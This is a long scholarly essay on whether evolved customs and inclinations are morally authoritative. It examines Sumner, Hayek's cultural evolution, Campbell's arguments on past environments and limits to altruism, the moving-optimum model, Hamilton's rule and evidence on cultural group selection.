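Suppose a white Georgian in 1850 comes to believe that slavery is wrong. If her society's mores determine what is wrong, she is mistaken, like someone who thinks the law allows what it forbids. If enough of her neighbours later come to agree with her, slavery becomes wrong and her belief becomes true, although her reasons for it haven't changed. Those reasons are about what masters do to slaves, not what her neighbours think, so it is odd that a change in her neighbours' opinions should make them good reasons.

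Sumner did want to leave room for reformers. He called free and rational criticism of traditional mores essential to the welfare of society, and he thought customs adjust to new conditions because people of the best reason and conscience dissent from them. But he called mores good if they are well adapted to the situation and bad if they are not, so a reformer can argue only about adaptation. She can object that slavery is holding back industry or provoking a war, but she has no case against it while cotton is selling well and there is no sign of trouble.

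The passage in which Sumner sounds most brutal helps the reformer more. He wrote that nothing but might has ever made right, meaning that once force has settled a question, people build their lives on the result and acquire real rights under it. His example was the war in which the United States took territory from Mexico. He said that most people now thought the war unjustified, but that this did not cancel the rights people had since acquired in the territory. But while people are still debating whether to do something, he argued, the might behind one side has nothing to do with whether that side is right. The reformer is still debating slavery, so by Sumner's own account, the power and long custom behind it are no argument against her.

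### Hayek on rules that groups did not design

The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) used social evolution to defend private property and markets against socialist planning. His last book, *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), gives the fullest version of this argument, in which social evolution went roughly like this:

1. Human instincts suit small bands whose members know one another and share their aims.
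2. Some groups happened to adopt rules about property, honesty, contract and exchange that held these instincts back. They did not understand what the rules would do.
3. The rules allowed strangers to trade, and allowed each person to act on knowledge that nobody else had, so these groups could support more people.
4. The groups grew and displaced others, and their rules spread.

Hayek called the outcome the extended order, a network of cooperation among vast numbers of people who never meet. He cited Campbell on the "repressive or inhibitory moral traditions" that restrain instinct, and both thought that much of morality goes against human nature.

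Many readers took Hayek's account of cultural evolution for normative sociologism. Angner (2004) points out in *Did Hayek Commit the Naturalistic Fallacy?* that Hayek described the orders that cultural evolution produces as "efficient", "beneficial" and "advantageous", and that critics accused him of trying to derive an "ought" from an "is". One critic argued that, on Hayek's view, every existing form of society must be good or it would not exist, so Hayek would have to accept even Nazism.

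Hayek denied claiming that the "results of group selection of traditions are necessarily 'good'", and he remarked that cockroaches have also lasted a long time without having moral value. He even denied that evolved rules always help the people who follow them to survive and multiply, because rulers have so often interfered in the process by force. In *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, Whitman agrees with the critics that evolved systems are not always desirable, but argues that Hayek did not say they were.

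Hayek did claim that the extended order could not continue without these particular traditions, and that abandoning them would doom a large part of mankind to poverty and death. This argument can be stated without mentioning evolution.

1. A large part of mankind depends on the extended order.
2. The extended order depends on private property, contract and the related rules.
3. So abolishing those rules would bring mass poverty and death.
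4. Nobody should bring about mass poverty and death.
5. So nobody should abolish those rules.

The fourth premise is the moral one, and almost everyone accepts it. The argument would be just as good if private property were a recent, deliberate invention. Evolution explains how the rules arose, but the second premise is a matter for economics. Hayek more or less said this when he called for economic analysis to show how such rules promote survival. To this extent, his politics does not need the premise that surviving traditions are good.

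However, it protects only what the order cannot do without. A country that sets up a public pension or taxes large inheritances still has property and contract, and whether such a measure endangers them has to be argued case by case. Hayek wanted something broader. He thought that understanding cultural evolution puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to change established rules. That does require inferring usefulness from survival, at least as a rule of thumb, because it assumes that rules that have lasted are likely to help in ways nobody has noticed.

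### Does group selection pick useful rules?

In a 1986 paper on Hayek's account of cultural evolution, the economist Viktor Vanberg argued that the idea of selection among groups fits badly with Hayek's usual practice of explaining social order by what individuals do. Individuals decide whether to follow a rule, and a rule that benefits the group may require each of them to give something up.

Imagine a town of ten merchants who each earn 100 a year from honest trade. A merchant who cheats passing strangers makes an extra 20, but the damage to the town's reputation reduces its trade by 50, a loss of 5 for each merchant. The cheat is 15 better off and the town as a whole is 30 worse off. Young merchants who imitate the richest man in town will learn to cheat. Once all ten cheat, honesty has died out even though it was the more useful rule, and each merchant earns 70 instead of 100.

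It can still win if the merchants punish cheats, or if honest towns displace dishonest ones faster than cheating spreads inside them. But Hayek has to show that these conditions held for the rules he cared about, just as Campbell had to say under what conditions social evolution works. *Was Hayek a Panglossian evolutionary theorist?*, a reply to Whitman, makes a related complaint. Pangloss, in Voltaire's *Candide*, believes that everything is for the best. The philosopher Daniel Dennett applies the name to the assumption that natural selection favours whatever is good for the species as a whole. A theorist can deny that every surviving society is good and still be Panglossian in Dennett's sense, by assuming that selection works for the benefit of groups.

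Even where it does, the benefit may not be one that anybody wants. In Hayek's account, the winning groups are those that support more people and displace their rivals. A rule that doubled a population but left everyone hungry would count as a success by this standard. *Hayek and the Forces of History* raises the case of rent seekers, people who use politics to secure special gains and ignore the honesty, fairness and respect for law that Hayek's order needs. If they are thriving now, someone who judges rules by their success so far has no grounds to object to them. Hayek could predict that a society full of rent seekers will eventually decline. That would be a reason to resist them now, but it rests on predicted harm, not on what has survived.

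Several fairly sympathetic discussions of the book reach similar conclusions. *The Evolution of the Market* accepts much of Hayek's account of morality but holds that a thing's success at replicating is not an adequate reason to leave it alone. *Bridging the Gap Between Evolution and Natural Law* suggests completing his liberalism with an ethic that goes beyond evolution without contradicting it. *The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual* recommends the book as a plea for modesty about inherited rules but finds little clear advice in it.

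Hayek's view is hard to turn into advice partly because he was ambivalent about criticism. He held that reason, like morality, is a product of evolution, and that we should not assume moral rules are valid only if reason endorses them. But he also held that evolved rules are open to critical scrutiny. If reformers carry the burden of proof, they must be able to meet it by showing through argument that a particular tradition is harmful or unnecessary.

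Roman property law is a good test, because Hayek admired it. He credited Rome with giving the world a model of private law built on the most absolute conception of private property. That law also let Romans own other people. The rule permitting slavery lasted for centuries, and Rome grew rich and displaced its rivals while following it, so on Hayek's account of selection it did about as well as a rule can. He could fairly answer that the extended order does not need slavery, since the modern world trades on a far larger scale without depending on it. But that answer relies on what the rule does to people and whether anyone still needs it, and he would have had to ask both questions even if Rome had lost to its rivals.

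## Why adaptations fit past environments

Rome's law of slavery lasted for centuries, so it evidently survived the conditions of those centuries, but that doesn't show it would have survived different ones. Campbell applied this reasoning to everything that evolution produces, in bodies as well as in customs. He said in his October 1974 talk that the adaptedness of such products is "always wisdom about past environments", and in his presidential address the following year he called the point a truism. How much it matters depends on how fast the environment changes and how fast selection can follow.

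### Selection without foresight

Whether a variant spreads depends on how well its carriers survive and reproduce in the conditions they live in, so later conditions do not affect it. For example, some hares turn white for the winter in a country where the snow usually lies until April. If the climate warms and the snow melts in March, white hares stand out against the bare ground and foxes catch more of them. Hares that turn brown early then leave more young, but only once the early thaws have begun. Even if a climatologist predicted the thaws fifty years ahead, the prediction would not affect which hares survive in the meantime.

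Campbell noted that Spencer drew his picture of evolution from embryology. An embryo develops towards something because it inherits instructions from ancestors that completed the same development. Spencer's picture makes it easy to miss that a species inherits no such instructions for its future evolution, because none of its ancestors have been through it.

Selection can produce something that looks like foresight as long as the future resembles the past. A hare starts to grow its white coat before the first snow because winter has always followed autumn. Campbell made a similar point about eyes, which work well although none of their cells understands what an eye is for. But people who hand down a custom without knowing why it works will find it hard to notice when it stops working.

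One of Campbell's biological examples was the way people get used to good fortune. Psychologists had found that people judge pleasures and successes against what they have had before and what they see others getting, so an improvement soon stops pleasing them. Campbell thought this restlessness had helped both rats and humans in their earlier environments. Now it makes it hard for planners to make people content by making them richer. He offered no measurements of the earlier benefit, so the example is plausible but not demonstrated.

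### How far a population falls behind

In 1993 Michael Lynch and Russell Lande analysed geneticists' standard model of delayed adaptation, which Reinhard Bürger and Lynch extended in 1995. The model describes a trait that varies by degrees, such as body size or the date a bird lays its eggs. At any time one value of the trait is best, and individuals leave fewer offspring the further they are from it. The best value shifts by k every generation.

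The result also depends on Va, the heritable variance in the population, and Vs, which measures how weak selection is. Selection can act on heritable variance because parents pass it on. When Vs is large, individuals some way from the best value do almost as well as those at it.

Suppose the best value starts to move away from a population that was well adapted.

1. While the average individual is still close to the best value, selection is feeble and the population hardly moves, so the gap grows.
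2. A wider gap makes selection stronger. In each generation the average moves towards the best value by about Va/Vs times the gap, a rule that *Polygenic adaptation after a sudden change in environment* derives from the underlying genetics.
3. Eventually the average also moves by k per generation, and the gap stops growing.
4. At that point k = L × Va/Vs, where L is the lasting gap. So L = k Vs / Va.

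*Stability and response of polygenic traits to stabilizing selection and mutation* (2014) gives the same result in different notation. In *Phenotypic lag and population extinction in the moving-optimum model*, Kopp, Nassar and Pardoux call the outcome permanent maladaptation. The population keeps evolving toward the optimum but remains behind it.

A lag of L multiplies the population's mean fitness by exp(−L²/2Vs). Suppose the trait has a standard deviation of 1, half of its variance is heritable (Va = 0.5), and selection is fairly weak (Vs = 25).

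| Shift per generation (k) | Lasting gap (L) | Loss of mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 0.02 | 1 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 39% |

If the environment shifts by 0.1 per generation instead of 0.02, the population lags five times as far behind but loses about twenty times as much fitness. If perfectly adapted individuals would leave 1.5 surviving offspring each, the population can lose at most a third of its fitness without shrinking. It reaches that limit when the environment shifts by about 0.09 per generation, and with faster change it shrinks towards extinction.

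Kopp and Matuszewski (2013) concluded in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* that real populations can seldom keep evolving faster than about 0.1 standard deviations per generation. Faster change happens, but it usually involves many deaths. During one drought, the average beak size in a population of Darwin's finches increased by 0.66 standard deviations, and 85% of the birds died.

The simple formula can exaggerate the lag, because Va does not stay fixed. Once the best value moves, rare variants become useful and spread. Kopp and Matuszewski report that heritable variance can rise up to fourfold in large populations, and *Strong amplification of quantitative genetic variation* finds that even slow, undirected movement of the best value can raise it a great deal. With Va at 2 instead of 0.5, the gap in the bottom row of the table would shrink from 5 to 1.25 and the loss from 39% to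 about 3%. The extra variance takes time to build up, though, and a population in a fast-changing environment may die out first. Individuals can also adjust during their own lives, as people do when they put on a coat, which leaves a smaller gap for selection to close.

Outside a model, biologists cannot observe a trait's best value directly, but they can estimate how far a population is from it by measuring the strength of selection. If the population is far behind, the individuals closest to the best value will have a marked advantage. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* applied this method to wild animals and reached the conclusion in its title.

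### Mismatch in other animals

Great tits time their laying so that the chicks hatch when caterpillars are plentiful, and warmer springs bring the caterpillars out earlier. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* cites a sixty-year field study in which laying shifted earlier by 0.021 standard deviations a year, or roughly 0.04 to 0.06 per generation. The paper's own simulations suggest that most species cannot sustain genetic change of more than 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations per generation, which would put the tits at or beyond the limit. But the simulations covered only genetic change, in populations of a thousand, and the researchers who studied the tits think that individual birds adjusting to spring temperatures can explain the trend so far. If they are right, the birds are coping because they inherited a flexible response,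 which will work as long as spring temperature reliably predicts when caterpillars appear.

Evolved preferences can lead animals to choose a habitat in which they do worse than they would have done elsewhere. Biologists call this an ecological trap. Aquatic insects provide some of the clearest cases, as *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* explains. They are attracted to surfaces that reflect polarised light, as streams do. Roads and buildings reflect it more strongly, so the insects lay their eggs there, and the eggs die.

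In eastern North America, the falcate orangetip, a native butterfly, has a similar problem with garlic mustard, an invasive plant. *The Invasive Plant, Alliaria petiolata, Is an Ecological Trap* reports that adults laid eggs on garlic mustard and at times preferred it. Larvae avoided feeding on it when they had a choice, and they could not survive on it. Drought stress made no significant difference to their survival. The study therefore shows a mismatch between the adults' egg-laying preference and the larvae's survival, though it leaves open how much garlic mustard harms wild populations in the long run.

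A population can also die out because it adapted too well to conditions that didn't last. Cattle ranchers introduced a species of plantain to a meadow where Edith's checkerspot butterflies had been laying on a native plant, and the butterflies evolved a preference for the plantain. When ranching stopped, other plants took over the meadow and the butterflies died out. *Plantago species are emerging model organisms for functional genomics and stress biology* reports that their original host was still plentiful, but selection had fitted them to a meadow with cattle.

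### Mismatch in human beings

To establish a human mismatch, researchers have to identify a trait that selection favoured, the past conditions in which it was advantageous, a change in those conditions, and some harm that the trait now does because of the change. The usual example is the taste for sweet things, which *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, a 2026 review, describes as a rule to eat sweet food at once. Where food was scarce and sweetness meant ripe fruit, the rule secured calories before they were gone. Most people can now get more sugar than they need, but they still have the urge to eat it.

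Conditions have clearly changed. *The Evolutionary Misfit*, a review from December 2025, lists abundant processed food, inactivity, cleaner and less varied surroundings, and artificial light at night. Longman and Shaw (2025), in *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, report that 55% of the world's people lived in urban areas by 2018, and that people in countries such as Canada, the United States and Britain now spend about 93% of the day indoors. They also review studies that link air pollution, noise, artificial light and microplastics to poorer reproductive, immune, cognitive and physical function.

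The review presents the idea that industrial change has outrun people's capacity to adapt only as a possibility, and discusses experiments that could test it. The review is therefore evidence that modern surroundings do harm, but its general explanation of the harm is still a hypothesis.

Much of the harm it describes is also irrelevant to normative biologism, which recommends following evolved inclinations. Only cases in which an inclination itself now harms people, as the taste for sugar does, count against that view. Soot damages people's lungs whatever they want or choose. One can call this a mismatch, since human lungs did not evolve among factories, but no instinct causes the harm.

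One test, *Outpaced by industry* (2026), which Shaw also co-wrote, reports that industrial environments reduce physical endurance. The study treats physical function as a key determinant of survival and reproduction, which it probably was for hunters. For people who buy their food, lower endurance may harm health without much affecting how many children they raise. The human population has grown roughly eightfold since 1800, which is hard to reconcile with a general fall in reproductive fitness, although medicine and plentiful food could be hiding some of the damage.

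The moving-optimum model can also help separate likely mismatches from unlikely ones. With the figures used above, a population closes 2% of the remaining gap in each generation. If industrialisation shifted the best value of some trait in a single step about 250 years ago, genetic change would have closed only 18% of the gap in the ten generations since, at 25 years per generation. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, or 480 generations, which is long enough to close nearly all of a gap that opened then. The ability of adults to digest milk spread among dairying peoples within that period.

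These figures are rough and describe an invented trait, and farming life changed over those 12,000 years. But they make a lag since the Industrial Revolution much more plausible than the popular idea that people still have entirely Stone Age bodies and minds. Anyone who says that an inclination has not changed since the Stone Age needs to explain why selection had so little effect on it. Perhaps it varied little from person to person, or was hardly a disadvantage in the new conditions.

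### When customs can keep up

Customs can change within a lifetime, so social evolution might adapt to changes that are too fast for genes. Campbell believed that it had produced useful moral rules in the past, but only because three conditions held. Selection had to favor the same direction of change for "hundreds and hundreds of years". Many units, such as tribes, towns or firms, had to compete. And each unit had to be such a small part of the environment that a change in one hardly affected what would succeed next.

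The neighbourhood laundries that he contrasted with nations meet these conditions fairly well. Suppose one laundry starts opening on Sundays and gains customers. Others copy it, and those that do not may close. People's clothes get dirty at the same rate as before, so whatever made Sunday opening worthwhile remains after the practice has spread.

Suppose a large country doubles its army. Its neighbours feel threatened and double theirs, so an army that would have been ample a few years earlier is no longer enough. The expansion has altered the conditions that made it look successful. Campbell feared that among nations this could produce runaway feedback, in which each change provokes a bigger one, instead of the steady correction that adaptation depends on. He also feared that imitation could make it worse.

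The small number of nations is a separate problem, because selection among so few groups is mostly chance, even when conditions stay the same. Suppose a custom raises a group's chance of surviving a century from 80% to 84%. With ten thousand groups that have the custom and ten thousand that lack it, about 8,400 of the first and 8,000 of the second will survive, a difference far too large to be luck. With ten groups on each side, the groups without the custom will do at least as well slightly more than half the time. In modern times, conditions also change within the century, because technology alters what a nation needs from one generation to the next.

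Campbell's argument is about whole nations and their economic systems. Selection could still operate among businesses, schools or churches, which are still numerous. Nations can also improve through deliberate planning, as when a government sees the results of another country's vaccination programme and copies it. Campbell put his hopes in such planning. He regarded thinking as a substitute for natural selection, in which people try out alternatives on paper or on a computer and keep those that do best according to some model of the world. Because the model is never perfect, he considered this method less reliable than real selection, but he saw no other way to produce new adaptations in time.

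### Military patriotism

Campbell used military patriotism as his example of a social adaptation that modern weapons have made obsolete. It seemed to him more uniform across tribes and nations than any religious ethic. It works against self-preservation and endangers a soldier's chance of having children. Yet Campbell observed that it was still so strong that political leaders could deal with divisions at home by mobilising for war without feeling like hypocrites.

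When armies fought with spears, a people that was ready to fight might lose some of its young men but keep its land, whereas two countries that are just as ready to fight with nuclear weapons can destroy each other. Campbell deplored the decline of traditional values but saw a possible benefit in it, since it might make nations less able to wage war.

Speaking in Washington shortly before the American bicentennial, Campbell called Patrick Henry, the Virginian politician who demanded liberty or death in 1775, a "great fool" for in effect offering his life to be misruled by Virginians instead of by Britons. The alternative, Campbell suggested, was to live in something like Canada. The example shows how far patriotism can override self-interest, but it is an odd example of an outdated adaptation, because Henry's contemporaries fought with muskets and their side won.

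The case against patriotism in the nuclear age is stronger, but incomplete. Arthur Keith's point that a country loses its independence if it will not resist an invader still holds, and most wars since 1945 have been fought with conventional weapons. Campbell acknowledged that he could not judge every military choice the same way. A fairer conclusion is that the conditions that rewarded military patriotism have partly disappeared, and that military patriotism has become far more dangerous where they have.

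### How much the premise proves

Past conditions shaped every adaptation, including those that still work well. People still break bones when they fall, babies still need years of care, and anyone who makes an agreement still risks being lied to, so a fear of heights, an attachment to one's children and a rule against fraud may be as useful as ever. Similarly, in the table above, a population whose surroundings change slowly enough loses only half a per cent of its fitness.

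New surroundings can even be better for an animal than its old ones. *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host* reports that in the 1980s, Edith's checkerspot butterflies at Rabbit Meadow, another of the species' habitats, had higher fitness on a new host plant to which they were poorly adapted than on the old one to which they were well adapted. So a poor fit between a trait and its surroundings is not enough to show that the animal would be better off back in the old ones.

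Campbell gave a reason to doubt his own verdict that most customs are still valid. He said social scientists do not understand past selection well enough to be certain when the relevant conditions have changed. That uncertainty affects a custom's defenders as much as its critics. Neither can settle the matter by pointing to the custom's age, although copying one's elders is sometimes sensible.

The past-worlds premise means that an official who gives his nephew a job cannot argue that favouring relatives must be wise because selection produced the tendency. It may have been wise in a small band, where relatives depended on one another for food and protection. But the official's town pays its engineers with money from people he has never met, who need someone who can keep their water clean. Favouring his nephew harms them if the nephew is a poor engineer, but not if he is the best candidate,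 and in that case the premise is no reason to turn him down.

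## Why biological selection limits altruism

Evolutionary biologists would expect the official to care more about his nephew than about the strangers who drink the town's water. Campbell's second argument addresses this difference in terms of biological altruism, which is behaviour that raises others' fitness and lowers the actor's own, whatever the motive. Selection easily produces such behaviour between close relatives, but Campbell argued that it works against self-sacrifice for larger groups whose members compete with one another to leave offspring. If he was right, evolved inclinations are a poor guide for anyone who wants to live in a society of strangers.

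### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the British biologist William D. Hamilton worked out that a gene for helping others will spread when rb > c, where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result, and r is the relatedness between them. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's gene. It is 1/2 for full siblings and for parent and child, 1/4 for half-siblings and for uncle and nephew, 1/8 for first cousins, and 0 for strangers.

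A gene that leads an uncle to have one fewer child therefore spreads only if it leads his nephew to have more than four extra children. Campbell quotes Hamilton's illustration, in which an animal wholly governed by its genes would die to save more than two brothers or more than eight first cousins, but never to save one individual. By the same arithmetic, such an animal would rob its brother whenever it could use at least half of what it took. For strangers r is 0, so no benefit to them makes up for any loss to the altruist.

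This limit applies only to altruism in the technical sense. Wolves that hunt elk in a pack all eat better, and a bird that gives a warning cry probably gains by it on balance, so they don't count as altruists. Neither does a parent who goes hungry to feed a child. The limit also concerns offspring, not motives, though some biologists have confused the two. Michael Ghiselin, whom Campbell quotes as one of the pessimists, wrote, "Scratch an 'altruist,' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed." But a father who loves his daughter is not a hypocrite just because such love helped his ancestors' genes to spread.

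### Sterile soldiers and fertile ones

Campbell called the obstacle "genetic competition among the cooperators" and explained it by comparing people with social insects. Termite soldiers are sterile, so one that fights when enemies attack the nest leaves no fewer offspring than one that runs away. Only the queen and her mates reproduce, and they do better if the soldiers are brave. In Hamilton's terms, c is 0, so selection favors bravery if it benefits a related queen at all. In a human army, a man who runs away may go home and raise children who inherit any genes that made him run.

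Male ants, bees and wasps have only one set of chromosomes and pass all of it to every daughter, so full sisters share three-quarters of their genes, whereas a mother and daughter share half. A female can therefore spread her genes better by raising a sister than by having a daughter. This can't be the whole explanation of insect societies, because termites have ordinary pairs of chromosomes. Termites and ants both have sterile workers and soldiers, and Campbell noted that the naked mole rats of Africa, the mammals most like social insects, do too.

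He admitted that insect nests are not entirely free of competition. For example, workers may become fertile when a queen dies. He also disagreed with Hamilton that kinship was enough to explain the insects' cooperation. He held that nests with better workers and soldiers must also have outlasted other nests, a process biologists call group selection.

### Two groups of altruists

Suppose a population consists of two groups of 100 people, with 80 altruists in the first and 20 in the second. Each person's fitness, measured in offspring, is 1 plus twice the altruists' share of the group, minus 0.5 if that person is an altruist. In the first group, altruists leave 2.1 offspring each and the others leave 2.6. In the second, altruists leave 0.9 and the others leave 1.4.

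| | Altruists | Others | Altruists' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, before | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| First group, after | 168 | 52 | 76% |
| Second group, before | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Second group, after | 18 | 112 | 14% |
| Both groups, before | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Both groups, after | 186 | 164 | 53% |

Altruists' share falls within each group, because the others get the same benefits and sacrifice nothing. But altruists' share of the whole population rises, because the first group more than doubles while the second grows by only 30%. If each group had started with 50 altruists, both would have grown equally, and altruists' overall share would have fallen to 43%.

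Whether altruism spreads depends on how unevenly altruists are distributed between groups. Geneticists measure this with a statistic called FST, the proportion of a trait's total variation that lies between groups. It is 0 if every group has the same mix, and 1 if everyone in one group has the trait and nobody in the other does. In the example it is 0.36. In large groups, FST can stand in for relatedness in Hamilton's rule. Each altruist here loses 0.5 and provides a total benefit of 2, so the altruists' overall share rises only if FST is above 0.25. With 75 altruists in one group and 25 in the other, FST would be exactly 0.25, and the overall share would stay at 50%.

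The altruists' gain may not last. If the two groups never mix, the altruists' overall share peaks at about 58% in the third generation and is below half by the sixth, because non-altruists are taking over the first group too. If everyone mixes after one generation and new groups form at random, the altruists' share falls from 53% to 46% in the next generation. Altruism can keep spreading only if altruists keep ending up in the same groups.

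In 1966 the American biologist George C. Williams revived a version of this argument that J. B. S. Haldane had published in 1932. Williams doubted that sizeable groups would come to differ much in how altruistic they are, because selection inside every group favours the selfish. Chance can fill a very small, inbred group with altruists, but Williams thought such a group would soon mix with its neighbours.

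Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson used examples like the one above in *Unto Others* (1998) to defend multilevel selection, the view that selection acts on both individuals and groups. They argued that biologists who look only at who does best within a group will miss altruism that evolves because some groups do better than others. They also treated families as groups in which altruists end up together, so Hamilton's rule and group selection need not conflict. Their argument seriously challenges the view that genetic altruism is impossible. But even in these examples, altruists do worse than others in their own group, so the dispute is about how often differences between groups are large enough to outweigh that disadvantage.

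### Norms that work against inclination

Campbell mostly agreed with Williams about vertebrates, but he thought people in cities cooperate far more than any other vertebrate does. His examples were kamikaze pilots, celibate priests, and people who keep promises even when doing so hurts their own chances of raising a family. He doubted that genes could produce this cooperation, so he attributed it to customs that restrain selfishness.

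This would explain why traditional moralities are so concerned with temptation. Campbell suggested that for every commandment there is probably a biological tendency that works the other way. He thought separate civilisations had very similar moral codes, which condemn cowardice in battle, greed, pride, and lying and theft within the group. Belief in an afterlife could help enforce such rules, because soldiers could hope for a reward after death and thieves whom nobody saw could still fear punishment. In 1991 Campbell proposed that burying royalty with good horses, weapons and jewels had made the afterlife more believable. He called these explanations weak and admitted that he had no scholarship to offer for the pattern they were meant to explain.

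Even if the pattern is real, it supports only part of Campbell's conclusion. A universal rule against theft shows that some people everywhere are tempted to steal, but it does not show that genes are responsible, or that most people would steal without the rule. Campbell was also impressed by Langdon Gilkey's *Shantung Compound*, which describes how missionaries and professors interned by the Japanese for several years behaved selfishly over food and space. Their behavior shows that scarcity can make principled people act selfishly, but it is weaker evidence that selection has given everyone selfish tendencies.

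When Campbell calls these tendencies selfish, or likens them to original sin, he is comparing the behaviour that best spreads an individual's genes with the behaviour that best keeps a complex society going. The first falls short only by the standard of the second, and someone has to choose that standard, so the labels are not a biological finding that human nature is flawed. If the standard were genetic fitness instead, the kamikaze pilot's behaviour would be defective. Campbell did not treat the needs of society as the final standard either, and warned that selection among groups favours organisations that perpetuate themselves, even at their members' expense.

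### Other accounts of the conflict

Boyd and Richerson (1976), in *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model*, agreed that genes and customs can favour different behaviour, but thought Campbell had settled too quickly on the reason. Their model treats genes and culture as two players in a game. Suppose that inherited tendencies and upbringing together determine how many children people have. Genes might spread best if people had six, while a custom might spread best if its followers had two and spent the time they saved on teaching other people's children. Selection favours the genes that do best given the custom, and the custom that does best given the genes. Change stops at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing alone. In this example, the equilibrium would probably lie between two and six children.

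Two chromosomes have no such conflict, because parents pass both on in the same way, so the same number of children is best for both. People learn customs, by contrast, over many years, often more from one parent than the other, and also from people who are not their parents. A celibate priest leaves no children but may pass his customs on to hundreds of people. In the model, a particular custom can lower its followers' genetic fitness, but culture as a whole must help fitness at least as much as it harms it, or selection would remove the capacity for culture.

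Conflict in this model therefore need not be between selfish genes and altruistic customs, since having two children is no more altruistic than having six. Boyd and Richerson also pointed out that animals evolve threat displays and mating rituals through selection in which a signal's value depends on what others do, and that language might have evolved in a similar way. Some human cooperation may therefore have evolved without group selection. They thought it premature to attribute the major elements of human behaviour to any one evolutionary cause.

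Alexander (1985), in *A Biological Interpretation of Moral Systems*, denied that morality has to oppose natural selection. He extended the idea of reciprocity, in which people help those likely to help them back, to situations where others are watching. If Ann helps Ben, Carl may decide that Ann is worth helping too. If Ann hurts Ben, Carl may punish her for fear of being next. Ann then has reason to be generous, or at least to look generous, and Carl has reason to get better at telling the difference. Alexander called this indirect reciprocity and argued that much of morality consists of it.

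Reciprocity probably explains much everyday decency, but help that benefits the helper overall is not biological altruism, so it falls outside the limit Campbell described. Campbell accepted that reciprocity could evolve where people live long, meet repeatedly and remember one another. It is a weaker explanation for the honesty of a taxpayer who could cheat undetected. Some researchers reply that people evolved in communities where they would meet almost everyone again, and that they now treat strangers generously by mistake. If so, kindness to strangers is an adaptation to past conditions, and a biologist who recommends following evolved inclinations because they serve fitness should advise against it.

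Another possibility is that customs changed the genes. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) proposed that people have "tribal social instincts", shaped jointly by genes, culture and selection at several levels. If a tribe's customs punish people who will not cooperate, selection will favour those who find cooperating easy. That would narrow the gap between morality and inclination that Campbell described, at least within the tribe. But the proposal also has to explain why there is so much conflict within tribes, and why people can organise on a much larger scale.

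### Evidence of selection between cultural groups

Migration weakens group selection on genes more than on customs. A woman who marries into another clan brings her genes but may take up the clan's customs, so the two clans can stay culturally distinct while their genes mix. For selection between cultural groups to matter, some groups must also replace others partly because of their customs.

Groups do replace one another in some places. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) estimated how often clans in New Guinea die out, and Turchin reports their figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, 18% of clans disappeared in each 25-year generation, usually when a clan lost a war and its members went to live with relatives elsewhere. Across the peoples in the study, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%.

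Even at that rate, selection would be slow. Suppose a custom halves a clan's risk of dying out, from 17% to 8.5% per generation, and the surviving clans fill the vacant places in proportion to their numbers. The custom would take about 45 generations, or more than 1,100 years, to spread from 10% of clans to 90%. Turchin adds that neighbouring clans usually belong to the same people and speak the same language, and that whole peoples rarely die out in New Guinea, which has more than a thousand languages. Frequent clan extinction is therefore poor evidence of selection between cultures there.

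Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath (2009) used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and attitudes, to measure how much neighbouring countries differ culturally (their cultural FST). They found that culture offers much more scope for group selection than genes do. They did not examine whether people cooperate more with those who share their culture.

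Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, tested this among four herding peoples of northern Kenya, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. They asked 759 people whether they agreed with 49 statements about how to behave, and used the answers to calculate cultural FST. It was at most 0.058 between clans of the same people and between Turkana territories, and ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between the four peoples. The largest genetic FST found in a study of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was only 0.002. If FST stands in for relatedness in Hamilton's rule, selection on genes in such a population would favour a sacrifice only if its benefit to the group was more than 500 times its cost. Selection on customs that differed as much as those of the four Kenyan peoples would require a benefit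 of between 5 and 12 times the cost.

Handley and Mathew then described 16 situations, such as sharing a well or stealing livestock, and asked whether the main character had acted rightly. The other person in each story was a stranger from the same clan, another clan or another people. Support for cooperating fell as cultural difference, measured by FST, grew. When FST rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that someone would endorse the cooperative act nearly halved. Differences in norms about raiding predicted the answers best.

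The result fits selection between cultural groups, but it has other possible explanations. People who already cooperate may become culturally similar by learning from one another. Geographical distance had no significant effect in the analysis, but its correlation with cultural difference was 0.93, which makes the two hard to separate. Handley and Mathew answer that raiding norms, the best predictor, were less closely correlated with distance, at 0.63. They also report that, contrary to the general pattern, the Rendille were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with other Rendille clans, with whom they had more in common. The Rendille are few and militarily weak and depend on the Samburu's friendship, so their elders may simply have judged that cooperation was in their interest.

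Other evidence is mixed. Handley and Mathew cite a study in which stronger competition between firms increased cooperation within them, which comes closer to showing cause and effect. But Gomila's *Testing the cultural group selection hypothesis in Northern Ghana and Oaxaca* reports that fieldwork in both multiethnic regions failed to support two central predictions of the hypothesis. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a 2020 review, notes that customs often work through reputation, kinship and punishment, and so may benefit the people who follow them. For instance, the whalers of Lamalera, on the Indonesian island of Lembata, use descent through the male line to decide who hunts with whom. A whaler who follows this rule gets a crew, so following it may not be a sacrifice.

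David Sloan Wilson reported a more confident conclusion from a five-day meeting on cultural evolution, where four working groups of researchers all judged that human cultures are adaptive mainly at the level of the group. The Kenyan and New Guinean data are not strong enough to establish this, but they do make it plausible that competition between groups shaped some norms. Hayek's account of the rules of property and exchange also depends on such competition.

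### Kindness inside, hostility outside

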